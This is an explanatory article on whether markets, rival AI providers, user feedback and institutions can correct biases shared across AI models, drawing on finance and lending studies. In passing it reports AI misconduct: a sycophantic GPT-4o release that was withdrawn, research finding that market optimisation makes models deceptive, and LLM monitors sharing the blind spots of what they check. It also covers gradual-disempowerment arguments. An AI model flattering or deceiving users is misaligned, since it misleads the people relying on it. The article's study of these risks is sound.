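# Can markets, competition, feedback and institutions correct biases that AI models share?

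## What a shared AI bias is and what it takes to correct one

A shared AI bias is a mistake that many AI models, or many users of one model, make in the same direction on the same kind of question. Very large numbers of investors, lenders and ordinary users now get advice from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and only a few companies build the leading ones. Other analysts usually disagree with an analyst who is wrong, but a widely used model gives its wrong answer to everyone who asks. Researchers and financial regulators disagree about whether traders, rival companies, complaining users and public institutions will reduce such a mistake, because these groups may have come to rely on similar models themselves.

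### Overrated shares and overrated borrowers

In *When LLMs Go Abroad*, Cao, Wang and Yi (2026) asked an American model, OpenAI's ChatGPT 4.1, and a Chinese model, DeepSeek R1, for forecasts on 4,978 companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. They gave each model the company's name and ticker and told it to act as a professional analyst without going online. Both models' training data ended in mid-2024, and the forecasts were for 31 December 2024.

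ChatGPT's price forecasts were on average 2.4 yuan higher than DeepSeek's, a gap of about 12.5% of the average actual price, and its errors were about 12% larger. The published averages imply that ChatGPT's forecasts were roughly 2.7 yuan too high and DeepSeek's roughly 0.3. Asking again did not remove the bias. Forecasts collected a week later correlated above 0.95 with the first set, and a gap of 1.7 yuan remained when the researchers switched to a newer ChatGPT variant and averaged 50 answers per company.

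The likely cause is missing news. Over two years, Chinese outlets ran about 27 articles on the average company in the sample, while American outlets ran fewer than two. When Cao and colleagues added summaries of the Chinese articles to both models' prompts, the gap was no longer statistically significant. They also found no significant gap for American companies or for 100 invented companies with Chinese-sounding names.

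For lenders the equivalent is still mostly a scenario. In April 2025 the Bank of England thought AI in credit-risk management was still in its infancy. Its *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) describes a scenario in which many firms build on the same open-source model components or data libraries, and one undetected error leads all of them to misjudge certain risks and misprice credit. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report for the EU body that monitors threats to the financial system, compares this with dependence on a handful of credit-scoring models. Monoculture is the usual name for many decision-makers relying on the same model, or on models that behave alike. In its 2026 response to a parliamentary inquiry, the Bank expected the risks from advanced AI to increase, "potentially rapidly", as financial firms deploy more of it.

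*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) does, however, document the bias within a single lender. It audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online platform and found that the platform's model underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. As a result, loans to Black borrowers and to men earned less. If a dozen lenders licensed that model, they would share its bias.

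Models share some quirks but not others. In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave six models equally strong arguments for buying and for selling each of 427 large American companies, ten times per company. The models' decisions were generally more one-sided for the biggest companies, significantly so in four of the six, but the sector with the most one-sided decisions varied by model. Lee and colleagues interpret the size result as a preference for big companies. But their score doesn't distinguish buying from selling, so it is better evidence that the models have firm opinions about big companies than that they favor them.

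### Random error, correlated error and constant bias

Suppose that N judges, who may be people or models, each estimate the value of a share. Judge i's estimate has three parts:

estimate = true value + b + eᵢ

The term b is the constant bias that every judge has on this kind of question. The term eᵢ is the rest of the judge's error, which averages zero over many questions and has variance s² (its average squared size). If the eᵢ are unrelated across judges, they are random error, and averaging cancels most of it because one judge is too high where another is too low. If the eᵢ tend to be high together on some shares and low together on others, the judges have correlated errors, and averaging cancels much less.

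How much less follows from a short calculation. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. For N judges that means N variances of s² and N(N − 1) covariances of rs². Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

[Ns² + N(N − 1)rs²] / N² = s²[(1 − r)/N + r]

The part with N underneath shrinks as judges join. The part rs² does not shrink at all.

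The average of n fully independent judges would have variance s²/n. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for n gives the effective number of independent judges, the number of fully independent judges who would carry as much information as the actual group:

n = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources provides only as much information as a smaller number of independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applies the survey statistician Leslie Kish's formula for that smaller number to panels of AI models.

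With r = 0.7, ten judges count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4. A thousand count as 1,000/700.3, which is still about 1.4. The ceiling is 1/r, however large the group, and even a weak correlation imposes a low one:

| Number of judges | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.5 | 1.4 |

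Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) found in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* that 0.7 is a realistic value for copies of one model. The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated. Real groups only approximate these conditions, but Kohli got nearly the same count with a method that doesn't assume equal correlation.

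None of this changes b. The average squared error of the group's estimate is b² plus the variance above, and b² does not depend on N. Suppose a share is worth 100, the models overestimate it by 10 on average, and each model's estimates have a further scatter of 10. A single model typically misses by about 14. The average of a hundred models with independent scatter typically misses by just over 10, and adding more models cannot bring that below 10.

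A low correlation between two models' errors does not rule out a shared bias. Correlation measures how the errors vary together around each model's own average error, so a constant bias doesn't affect it. For example, if two models' estimates are both 10 too high on average and their remaining errors are unrelated, the correlation is zero. The models then count as two independent judges, even though they share the whole bias.

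A constant bias is the easiest error to remove once somebody knows about it, because one can subtract the same amount from every answer. That doesn't work for correlated errors that run high on some questions and low on others. Whether a bias looks constant can depend on how finely one sorts the questions. ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese shares look uniformly optimistic until one splits the companies by what the American press missed. Cao and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's forecasts were about 3 yuan above DeepSeek's for companies whose bad news appeared almost entirely in Chinese outlets, and about 0.7 yuan below for companies whose good news did. Subtracting 2.4 yuan from every ChatGPT forecast would widen the gap for the second group.

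### How a bias compounds

A bias compounds when biased outputs become inputs to other decisions, prices or the training of later models. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) point out that most research on shared errors looks at one-off decisions. But in a market, traders' orders move the price and later orders respond to the new price, so an error can build on itself.

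Suppose each round of decisions adds a new error b and carries over a fraction a of the previous round's total. The total settles at b/(1 − a), which is twice b if half carries over and ten times b if nine tenths do. If everything carries over, the total grows without limit. A corrective force, meaning any process that tends to shrink a shared bias once it exists, lowers either b or a.

There is little evidence so far that model bias spreads into human decisions. Cao and colleagues compared earnings forecasts for Chinese companies by analysts at American and Chinese brokerages, before and after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. The American-based analysts became more optimistic relative to the others, by 0.4% of the share price, and the shift followed the same gaps in news coverage as ChatGPT's errors. The researchers acknowledge that nobody knows which of these analysts used ChatGPT. They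 found no significant shift for American companies, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the Chinese one. Slides for the same work put it at 0.26%, with a standard error of 1.3% (Wang, Cao and Yi, 2026).

In lending, repayment records could create this loop. Lenders who overrate a type of borrower lend more to it. Easy credit lets weak borrowers refinance instead of defaulting, so the low default rate seems to confirm the lenders' rating. The Bank of England compares this to 2008, when collective mispricing of risk helped feed a debt bubble. When such an error surfaces, several large lenders take losses at once and may cut credit to everyone.

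Models can also come to share a bias when one is trained on another's outputs, which can pass on mistakes as well as knowledge. Press reports in January 2025 carried allegations that DeepSeek had trained partly on ChatGPT's outputs. If that is true, it would help to explain why the two models agree about American companies.

### Four corrections and what each one needs

The dispute is about whether four forces can correct a bias that AI models share. The first is arbitrage, which is trading against a wrong price for profit and pushes the price towards its correct value. The second is differences between providers, which let a user who compares models spot a bad answer and switch. The third is feedback, because users can complain and the company can retrain the model. The fourth is adaptation by institutions such as regulators, banks and professional bodies, which can change their rules and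 checks.

These work through different people and at different speeds, but each needs the same four things:

1. Someone whose error differs. This may be a person or firm with an independent judgement, meaning one formed from evidence or methods that do not pass through the shared models, or it may be a model with different faults.
2. A way to notice. The surest is outcome feedback, later evidence from the world that shows whether a decision or prediction was right.
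3. A reason to act, such as profit, legal liability or the fear of losing customers.
4. The means to make the change last, so that the bias does not return with the next user or the next version of the model.

Different people can meet different requirements for correcting a bias. For example, a user may notice the mistake and a company may fix it. But if any requirement is not met, the correction stalls.

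ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese companies met some of these conditions better than others. DeepSeek's error on share prices was clearly different from ChatGPT's. DeepSeek was less helpful on earnings because both models' forecasts were too high. Taken at face value, the published averages put DeepSeek's forecasts about 30% above the actual figure and ChatGPT's at about double it. People can notice a bias when two models disagree, since the gap is a sign that at least one is wrong, but they needed the actual share prices from December 2024 to tell which.

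It is less certain that anyone has a reason to act. Investors who overpay have a reason if they trace the loss to the model. Traders have a reason to bet against the bias only if enough ChatGPT users buy to move the price, and Cao and colleagues did not test whether they do. Pasting in the news fixed the forecasts in that conversation but did not change the model, so the next user who asks without the articles gets the same biased forecast. Users can switch on web search instead of pasting in articles, but it removed only 78% of the price gap.

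In the lending audit, by contrast, the platform lacked the means to correct the model's error. It had a reason to do so, because mispriced loans cost it profit, and its loan records were enough to expose the error. Coots and colleagues showed that adding race and gender to the model would correct it, but lenders leave those characteristics out to comply with fair-lending law.

There are three views on how often all four conditions hold. The first is that they hold often enough for markets, competition and institutions to eventually correct a shared mistake, because a mistake that many people make is a large opportunity for whoever sees it. The second is that the traders, rivals and evaluators who should correct such mistakes increasingly use similar models, so they make the same mistakes or fail to notice them. The third is that somebody has to build in diversity deliberately, because each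 firm gains by choosing the most capable model available even when, as Ross and colleagues argue, everyone would be better off with a more varied mix of models.

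## The view that markets, competition and institutions correct shared mistakes

In the 1940s and 1950s, economists writing about prices argued that markets correct shared mistakes. More recent writers have made similar arguments about AI companies competing for customers and about the organizations that use their models. Few of these writers had shared AI bias in mind, so the strength of their case depends largely on whether their assumptions still hold when many people consult the same models.

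### Speculators who lose money

The best-known version comes from the American economist Milton Friedman's 1953 article "The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates". Tavlas (2023), in *The Case for Flexible Exchange Rates in 1953 and 1969*, ranks it among the most influential articles on exchange rates of its era. Friedman was answering people who thought speculators make prices unstable. That claim, he wrote, is "largely equivalent to saying that speculators lose money", because they can push a price away from its proper level only if, on average, they buy when it is high and sell when it is low.

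Suppose a share is worth 100 and the users of a biased model bid it up to 110. Anyone who sells to them at 110 and buys back at 100 earns 10 per share, and those sales push the price back down. The blog post *Milton Friedman on exchange rate policy #3* describes a slower effect. Speculators who keep buying overvalued currencies earn nothing in the long run and soon have to find other work, so speculators who stabilize prices make up a growing proportion of those who remain. The Tokyo Foundation for Policy Research's *Two Views of Speculation in Financial Markets* (2010) calls this Friedman's "Darwinian" model.

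The slower effect, in which biased traders lose their money, can take many years. If they start with half the money in a market and lose 5% a year relative to everyone else, they still have about 37% of it after ten years. Friedman's argument is much more persuasive when somebody bets against the error early than when correction depends on biased traders running out of money.

Bankruptcy also removes traders and leaves the model in place. When a trader goes broke on ChatGPT's advice, the next one can open an account and ask ChatGPT the same question. So Friedman's argument depends on two premises: some traders with enough money don't share the error, and newcomers who do share it don't keep replacing the losers. (Even traders who are right can run out of money or patience before the price turns, which economists call the limits to arbitrage.)

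Economists disputed the argument well before AI. Ljungqvist's *Destabilizing Exchange Rate Speculation* models a market in which lasting shocks to money growth lead speculators to buy strong currencies and sell weak ones, making the exchange rate more volatile. When the shocks are temporary, speculators steady the rate, as Friedman expected. But a volatile price may still be accurate, so the model is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that matters for shared bias, that traders profit by pushing wrong prices towards the right ones.

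### Knowledge that the model doesn't have

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) started from the observation that nobody has all the knowledge an economy depends on. It exists only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" among many people, and much of it concerns a particular time and place. For example, a shipper knows which steamer is about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows of an opportunity that will be gone next week.

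Prices let other people benefit from this knowledge without having it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears or someone finds a new use for the metal. The few people who know about it change what they buy and sell, the price rises, and tens of thousands of others use less tin without learning why.

Friedman's speculators have to recognize that a price is wrong, but Hayek's shipper only has to act on what he knows. Similarly, an investor in Shenzhen who reads in the local paper that a factory has closed can sell the company's shares without knowing that ChatGPT overrates them. If enough such investors trade, the price will reflect the Chinese news that ChatGPT missed in the study by Cao and colleagues.

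Hayek also thought that knowledge of this kind can't be turned into statistics and sent to a central planner. Models trained on text have a similar limitation. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write that much of what organizations know is not written down. If so, people on the spot will keep some advantage over even a very capable model.

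The argument assumes that people act on their own knowledge, which Hayek could more or less take for granted in 1945. Today an investor in Shenzhen who has bad news about a factory might ask a chatbot before selling, find its optimism convincing and keep the shares. The price would then not reflect that news.

Neither argument covers answers that nobody trades on. If a model gives thousands of patients the same wrong account of a drug's side effects, there is no price to correct and no obvious way to profit from knowing better. On the hopeful view, customers and institutions would have to correct mistakes like that.

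### Customers who switch

The argument for product markets is that a company whose model makes visible mistakes loses customers to a company whose model doesn't, and the fear of losing them gives companies a reason to fix their models.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence is the self-driving car industry, where they believe safety helped companies succeed. Waymo was cautious, had the best safety record and led the market. Cruise expanded more aggressively, lost its license and was due to close in 2025. Uber's self-driving unit had a notoriously lax safety culture, and Uber had to sell the unit. Tesla was facing lawsuits, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought it too early to say how much its attitude to safety would hurt it.

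This evidence covers only four companies, and regulators supplied some of the pressure that is supposed to come from customers, since Cruise was set back by losing its license. Narayanan and Kapoor also offer a counterexample. Social media companies have competed hard without making their feeds much safer, partly because it is difficult to trace a harm to a feed. When a car hits someone, it is easy to tell which company made it. Bad advice from a chatbot often seems closer to the social media case, because an investor who followed it and overpaid for a share by 10% may well blame the market rather than the chatbot.

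*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) argues formally that competition can help users even when every provider is flawed. It assumes that each AI company has its own aims, none of which match the user's, but that some weighted average of those aims comes close. Under this assumption, a user who can consult all the companies' models can do as well as with a single model that perfectly shares the user's aims.

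A simplified example shows what this requires. Say the user wants accurate share forecasts, and company i would like to push them up or down by bᵢ. The companies' aims average out to the user's if there are weights w₁, w₂ and so on, none of them negative and not all zero, for which

w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … = 0

If one company wants forecasts 10 too high and another wants them 5 too low, weights of one third and two thirds cancel the errors. No positive weights can do this if the second company wants forecasts 5 too high instead, because a sum of positive numbers can't be zero. Adding a third company that also wants forecasts that are too high doesn't help.

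The theorem requires providers to be, in the researchers' words, "sufficiently differently misaligned", so it offers no protection against a bias that every provider shares. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), a follow-up, extends the result to many users with different aims, provided that companies can tailor their models to each user. Both papers are about what AI companies want, and they leave open whether competition works as well against unintentional mistakes. ChatGPT's forecasts for Chinese companies, for example, were probably wrong because of missing news.

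*Communication Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the competition argument to biased chatbots. The researchers want competition to play an essential part in correcting bias, because removing biased content can look like censorship and makes the AI company an editor. They expect competition to help when several models are about equally accurate overall but lean in different directions on particular questions. They don't think competing for market share is enough, so they also want users to have a say in how the models are governed. They worry that AI companies bear little of the risk they create.

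Customers must also be able to switch providers. *Contested Ground* (2025), a paper from an economic consultancy, found that business customers were using several AI providers at once, probably because earlier technologies had locked them in. But in July 2026, *Up the Stack*, by Narayanan and Kapur, warned that the leading AI companies were aggressively expanding from models into the products built on them, which could lock customers in and reduce competition.

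For markets to correct shared mistakes, customers also have to reward accuracy, which they don't always do. Experiments in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) showed that optimizing models for success in a market can make them misaligned. Companies profit from persuasive sales pitches and influencers from engaging posts, while the public bears most of the harm from any deception. If users prefer a confident or flattering answer to a correct one, competition will make the bias worse.

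Even with many providers, a product market can therefore correct errors only if the providers' errors differ and customers notice them, care about them and are free to switch.

### Organizations that adopt slowly and keep checks

*AI as Normal Technology* is mainly an argument about institutions. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, which took decades to raise productivity because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and slowest where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 cases where software predicted people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as insurance and criminal-risk scoring. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods.

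Slow adoption gives people time to find errors before too much depends on them. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, made by the medical software company Epic. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so during testing it had been using the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. Hospitals could discover the tool's failures because they could see which patients developed sepsis. But the case also shows that a shared error can pass testing and reach several hospitals before anyone catches it.

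Chatbots have had similar failures. The early Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in long conversations, which Microsoft's developers evidently didn't expect people to have. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering version of GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to keep checks on AI mostly out of self-interest: "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." They think market forces will often be an adequate incentive and that regulation should fill the gaps. These checks include audits before and during use, monitoring for unusual behavior, and automatic stops. Exchanges got new automatic stops after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which high-speed automated trading probably played a part.

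*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) restates Kapoor and Narayanan's core argument that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives individuals, companies and governments "many points of leverage". Their best historical example, from *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), is computer security. The early internet let malicious programs spread from machine to machine and do billions of dollars of damage. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, automating their testing and getting better at distributing fixes, and governments didn't restrict access to computers. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the transition was painful, and that for a time teenagers could bring down major websites.

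They now insist more strongly that institutions need help. The same 2026 essay calls the American government's record on this kind of preparation underwhelming. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes institutions as an important source of stability but says they "need serious reforms". *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) limits the whole framework to a world without some sharp break, such as AI systems that rapidly improve themselves.

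One premise of the institutional argument is that people find a technology's errors faster than its use spreads. That is plausible for hospital software, which somebody has to approve, buy and install, but less so for a chatbot that anyone can open on a phone. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, and they stress that this came to at most 3.5% of working hours. But hours are a poor measure of exposure to bad advice, because asking a chatbot where to put your pension takes only a minute.

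The other premise is that the checks don't share the bias. Narayanan and Kapoor recognize the general danger. They note that malicious programs spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s because so many computers ran it, and they favor competition, open models and multiple regulators. But their list of promising safety techniques includes using language models to judge whether an AI system's proposed actions are safe. If the model doing the judging has the same blind spot as the system, it will approve the resulting mistake.

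### Are human experts any better?

Defenders of AI advice can also reply that its critics compare it with an ideal, when the fair comparison is with whatever judgement it replaces. Human experts share errors too, since they attend the same schools and read the same journals. Kapoor and colleagues make a similar point about self-driving cars, which meet resistance even though they are safer than human drivers.

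For advice, the comparison depends on whether the errors add up across people. By the formula in the previous section, the average squared error of a very large group's estimate is close to b² + rs². Suppose humans and AI models share the same bias b of 5, but the humans have twice the scatter:

| Judges | Scatter (s) | Correlation (r) | Typical miss, one judge | Typical miss, average of a very large group |
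|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 10 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Humans, fairly similar | 20 | 0.3 | 20.6 | 12.0 |
| Humans, more independent | 20 | 0.1 | 20.6 | 8.1 |

A patient who sees one doctor is better off with the AI whether the correlation between human errors is 0.1 or 0.3. But a market price combines many people's estimates, so replacing humans with AI improves it if the correlation is 0.3 and makes it worse if the correlation is 0.1. With these numbers, the break-even point is 0.175. The baseline argument therefore assumes that humans' errors were already fairly similar, and showing that a model beats the average expert doesn't establish this.

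The comparison also has to account for how errors change over time. When experts disagree, one of them may be right and able to persuade the rest. If AI advice replaces them all, the initial error may be smaller but last longer.

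## The view that the correctors make the same mistakes

The optimistic arguments all depend on someone whose errors differ from everyone else's. Skeptics reply that traders, auditors and regulators each have a good reason to use the same model as everyone else, and so share its errors, because it is often more accurate than anything they could produce alone. The best-known formal version of this argument is about hiring.

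### Why two firms give up their own judgement

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, imagine two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or use a vendor's algorithm. The evaluators are equally accurate and their errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate, but firms that use it get identical rankings. The firms hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

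Suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. In the Mallows model, a standard way to describe imperfect rankings, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed number. Let that number be 2 for the evaluators and 2.2 for the algorithm, which makes the algorithm slightly more accurate. A firm's average hire is then worth:

| This firm uses | Its rival uses | Hiring first | Hiring second | Average |
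|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | Algorithm | 73.9 | 50.0 | 61.9 |
| Evaluator | Algorithm | 71.4 | 51.3 | 61.4 |
| Algorithm | Evaluator | 73.9 | 54.3 | 64.1 |
| Evaluator | Evaluator | 71.4 | 52.7 | 62.1 |

A firm gets a better hire on average by using the algorithm, whatever its rival does. So both firms use it and get 61.9 each, although they would have got 62.1 each if both had kept their evaluators.

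The loss comes from the second hire. Once the rival has taken the algorithm's top-ranked candidate, a firm using the same list gets the runner-up, worth 50 on average. A different evaluator, even a less accurate one, would pick someone worth 51.3 on average, because it might rate highly someone the algorithm missed. But a firm doesn't know in advance whether it will hire second, and the algorithm's advantage of 2.5 when hiring first outweighs the loss of 1.3 when hiring second.

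Kleinberg and Raghavan's theorem states that, however accurate the evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that produces this result. It assumes that the probability of each ranking changes smoothly with accuracy, that rankings approach the true order as accuracy rises, and that a more accurate ranking gives a better top choice, even after someone removes candidates from it. It also needs two less obvious conditions:

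- **Preference for the first position.** When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is worth more on average than the second candidate on that list. This means that the firm hiring second does better with a fresh ranking than with a shared one of the same accuracy.
- **Preference for weaker competition.** A firm that hires second with its own evaluator does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

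The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as the evaluators. If the rival uses it, the first condition means that a firm prefers its own evaluator. If the algorithm were nearly perfect, the firm would prefer the algorithm. Somewhere in between, the firm is indifferent. Writing F for the average value of the first hire and S for that of the second, at that point

F(algorithm) + S(algorithm after algorithm) = F(evaluator) + S(evaluator after algorithm)

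The left side is the two firms' total if both use the algorithm. By the second condition, the last term is smaller than S(evaluator after evaluator). The left side is therefore smaller than F(evaluator) + S(evaluator after evaluator), which is the total if both firms keep their evaluators. If the algorithm were very slightly better, each firm would strictly prefer it, but their total would still be lower than with the evaluators.

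In the example, this happens only when the algorithm's number is between about 2.14 and 2.22. With a better algorithm than that, both firms gain by sharing it. The effect is usually small where anyone has calculated it. Kleinberg and Raghavan report a loss of about 4% in one two-firm example, and in a three-firm example the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, but in another standard model, Plackett-Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference.

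The theorem shows why people who could have corrected a shared bias might sensibly give up their independent judgement. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that the resulting losses may be hard to notice, because no sudden failure draws attention to them. But the theorem is about random errors, so it doesn't show that a shared bias does much damage.

Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, put a limit on the damage and showed how bias loosens it. (This is Robert Kleinberg; the 2021 theorem is Jon Kleinberg's.) For any number of firms, the best achievable total is at most twice what firms get when each chooses its own source of advice. This requires every source to be at least as likely to put two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If the right order can be as little as 1 − δ times as likely as the wrong one, the limit becomes

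1 + 1/(1 − δ)²

With δ = 0 the limit is 2, and with δ = 0.5 it is 5. If there is no restriction on how the advice can be wrong, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms, although the researchers call their example of this unrealistic. These are worst cases, and actual losses may be much smaller, but the guarantee is weakest when the advice is systematically biased.

### Who gains and who loses in a large market

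In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2024) extended the argument to many firms and many applicants. Their model has fewer jobs than applicants, and applicants have their own favorite firms. Each firm's estimate of an applicant is the applicant's true value plus noise. Under monoculture all firms share the same estimate, and otherwise each firm gets its own.

Firms lose more from monoculture here than in the two-firm case. When firms estimate each applicant's value separately, an applicant gets a job if the highest estimate clears a cutoff that all firms share. With many firms, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by nearly the same amount for everybody, so almost all the jobs go to the best applicants. Under monoculture, all firms use the same estimate of an applicant, so adding firms doesn't make hiring more accurate.

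Applicants do better on average. The number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without, but anyone whose single estimate clears the cutoff can work at any firm and goes to their favorite. Some strong applicants lose out because their estimate was unlucky. They would probably have found a job if firms had judged them separately, and sending more applications doesn't help them. *Correlation of Rankings in Matching Markets* (2025) also finds that correlated rankings are more efficient for applicants, but that inequality can grow if the correlation is stronger for one group than another.

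Peng and Garg tested the model on American census data, with five firms using simple statistical models to pick people with high incomes. In 47 of 50 trials with Texas data, firms using five different models chose more accurately than firms sharing any one of the five. With California data, they did so in only 19 of 50, possibly because the noise didn't have the shape the theorem requires. If very large errors are common enough, separate estimates can even do worse than a shared one.

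Peng and Garg leave out biased evaluations, but the effect of a shared bias is easy to work out. If every firm overrates every applicant by 10, the cutoff rises by 10 and the same people get jobs. If every firm underrates graduates of one college by 10, even the highest estimate for each of them is 10 lower than it would be without the bias, and adding firms doesn't fix that.

Raghavan himself now thinks critics have overstated the problem. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that human evaluators also make correlated errors, such as overrating attractive candidates. They argue that a firm whose rivals all rely on one algorithm can profit by looking for information the algorithm lacks, and that a single algorithm could combine many separate estimates. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that all used the average of everyone's estimates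 hired better than firms that each used their own.

Averaging would still not remove a shared bias. The profit argument is more relevant, but it requires a firm that can get outside information cheaply enough. Hedden and Raghavan also suggest that bias is easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm. That seems right when an investigator suspects a bias and has the data to test for it.

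They find a different objection to monoculture more compelling, which is that a hiring platform that stops showing a candidate gets no evidence of whether it was wrong about them. Lending would have the same problem, because borrowers whom every model underrates get no loans and so leave no repayment record. Borrowers whom every model overrates do get loans, and some of them default. Outcome feedback can therefore correct excessive optimism much more easily than excessive pessimism.

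### When institutions stop checking one another

*Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people influence the economy, the state and culture partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and deciding what to buy, and partly because companies and governments need their work and cooperation. If AI replaces more and more human work and thinking, both kinds of influence weaken, even if no AI system is trying to seize power.

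Kulveit and colleagues argue that the links between the economy, politics and culture can spread damage as well as correct it. Voters can elect a government that regulates a harmful industry, and journalists can expose a government that won't. But economic power also influences politics and culture, and cultural changes affect how people vote and spend. If all three areas come to depend on AI, their checks on one another may weaken together, and people may be unable to reverse the loss.

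That argument is about loss of control, but a shared bias can also defeat several checks at once. Suppose the market, the regulator and the press each miss one serious error in ten. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same error one time in a thousand. If half of each one's misses come from a model that misleads all three at once, all three miss the same error about one time in twenty.

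The economist Tyler Cowen objects to the argument in his Marginal Revolution blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), saying he finds no real argument that AI systems will collude against people. He doubts that American and Chinese AI systems would cooperate much, and thinks "checks and balances forever" is far more likely. That is a reasonable objection to the idea that people will lose control, but models can share a bias without colluding. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both overestimated Chinese companies' earnings, probably without any coordination.

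*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online essay, argues that the convincing accounts of humans gradually losing control to AI depend on AI systems with the wrong goals or end with a few people holding all the power. It says that owners of capital would still receive income, that leaders of countries and AI companies could ask truthful AI systems whether they were about to lose control, and that a gradual problem would leave time for a response. Shared bias weakens the point about truthful advice, because a model can honestly report its best estimate and still be wrong. A leader who asks a second model with the same gap in its training data will get the same answer.

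Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down. He expects people to organize, resist and come into conflict over AI, possibly well before the most advanced systems arrive. This is plausible for harms people can see, such as losing their jobs, but less so for a bank loan at slightly the wrong interest rate, since few borrowers would know they had anything to protest.

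### A trader, an auditor and a regulator

Suppose a bank has lent $1 billion to small exporters. The popular AI models predict that 2% of this money will be lost, because their training data lacks the local newspapers that carried most of the bad news about these exporters. The bank has set aside $20 million, but it will lose 6%, or $60 million. A trader could bet against the bank's shares, its auditor could demand larger reserves, and the regulator could investigate, but all three consult similar models.

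A correction needs someone whose error differs, but each of the three gets an answer close to 2%, so the correction stalls almost immediately. A loan officer who has visited the exporters, or a supplier they haven't paid, may know better and can start a correction by selling the bank's shares or warning the auditor.

People are also unlikely to notice the error from the experts' opinions, because the experts agree. The auditor sees a steady share price, the regulator sees a clean audit, and the trader sees both. If the correlation between their errors is 0.7, the three count as only 1.25 independent judges. The exporters' failure to pay can still expose the mistake. They will miss payments whatever the models predicted, although the bank can hide this for a while by refinancing their loans.

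Those missed payments also change the incentives to act. Before they appear, betting against the bank costs the trader money, and an auditor who overrules a widely used model has to justify it to an angry client. Afterwards, the trader can profit from the $40 million shortfall, and the auditor and the regulator have to worry about being blamed.

A lasting correction depends mostly on the regulator. The trader's bet lowers one bank's share price but doesn't change the models. The regulator can require every bank to compare its models' predictions with its repayment records. That check can work even if the regulator uses the same model as the banks, because the repayment records don't come from the model.

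## How alike the errors of competing models are

If the trader, the auditor and the regulator in the bank example had each asked a different company's model, one of them might have spotted the bad loans. That depends on whether rival models make different mistakes. Several research groups have tested this since 2025, mostly by comparing models' wrong answers to exam questions and their errors in forecasting events.

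### Picking the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, the average was 60%. Each question there has three wrong answers, so models choosing among them at random would have agreed a third of the time. On a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, the average across pairs of 349 models was 42%, against about 13% for random choices.

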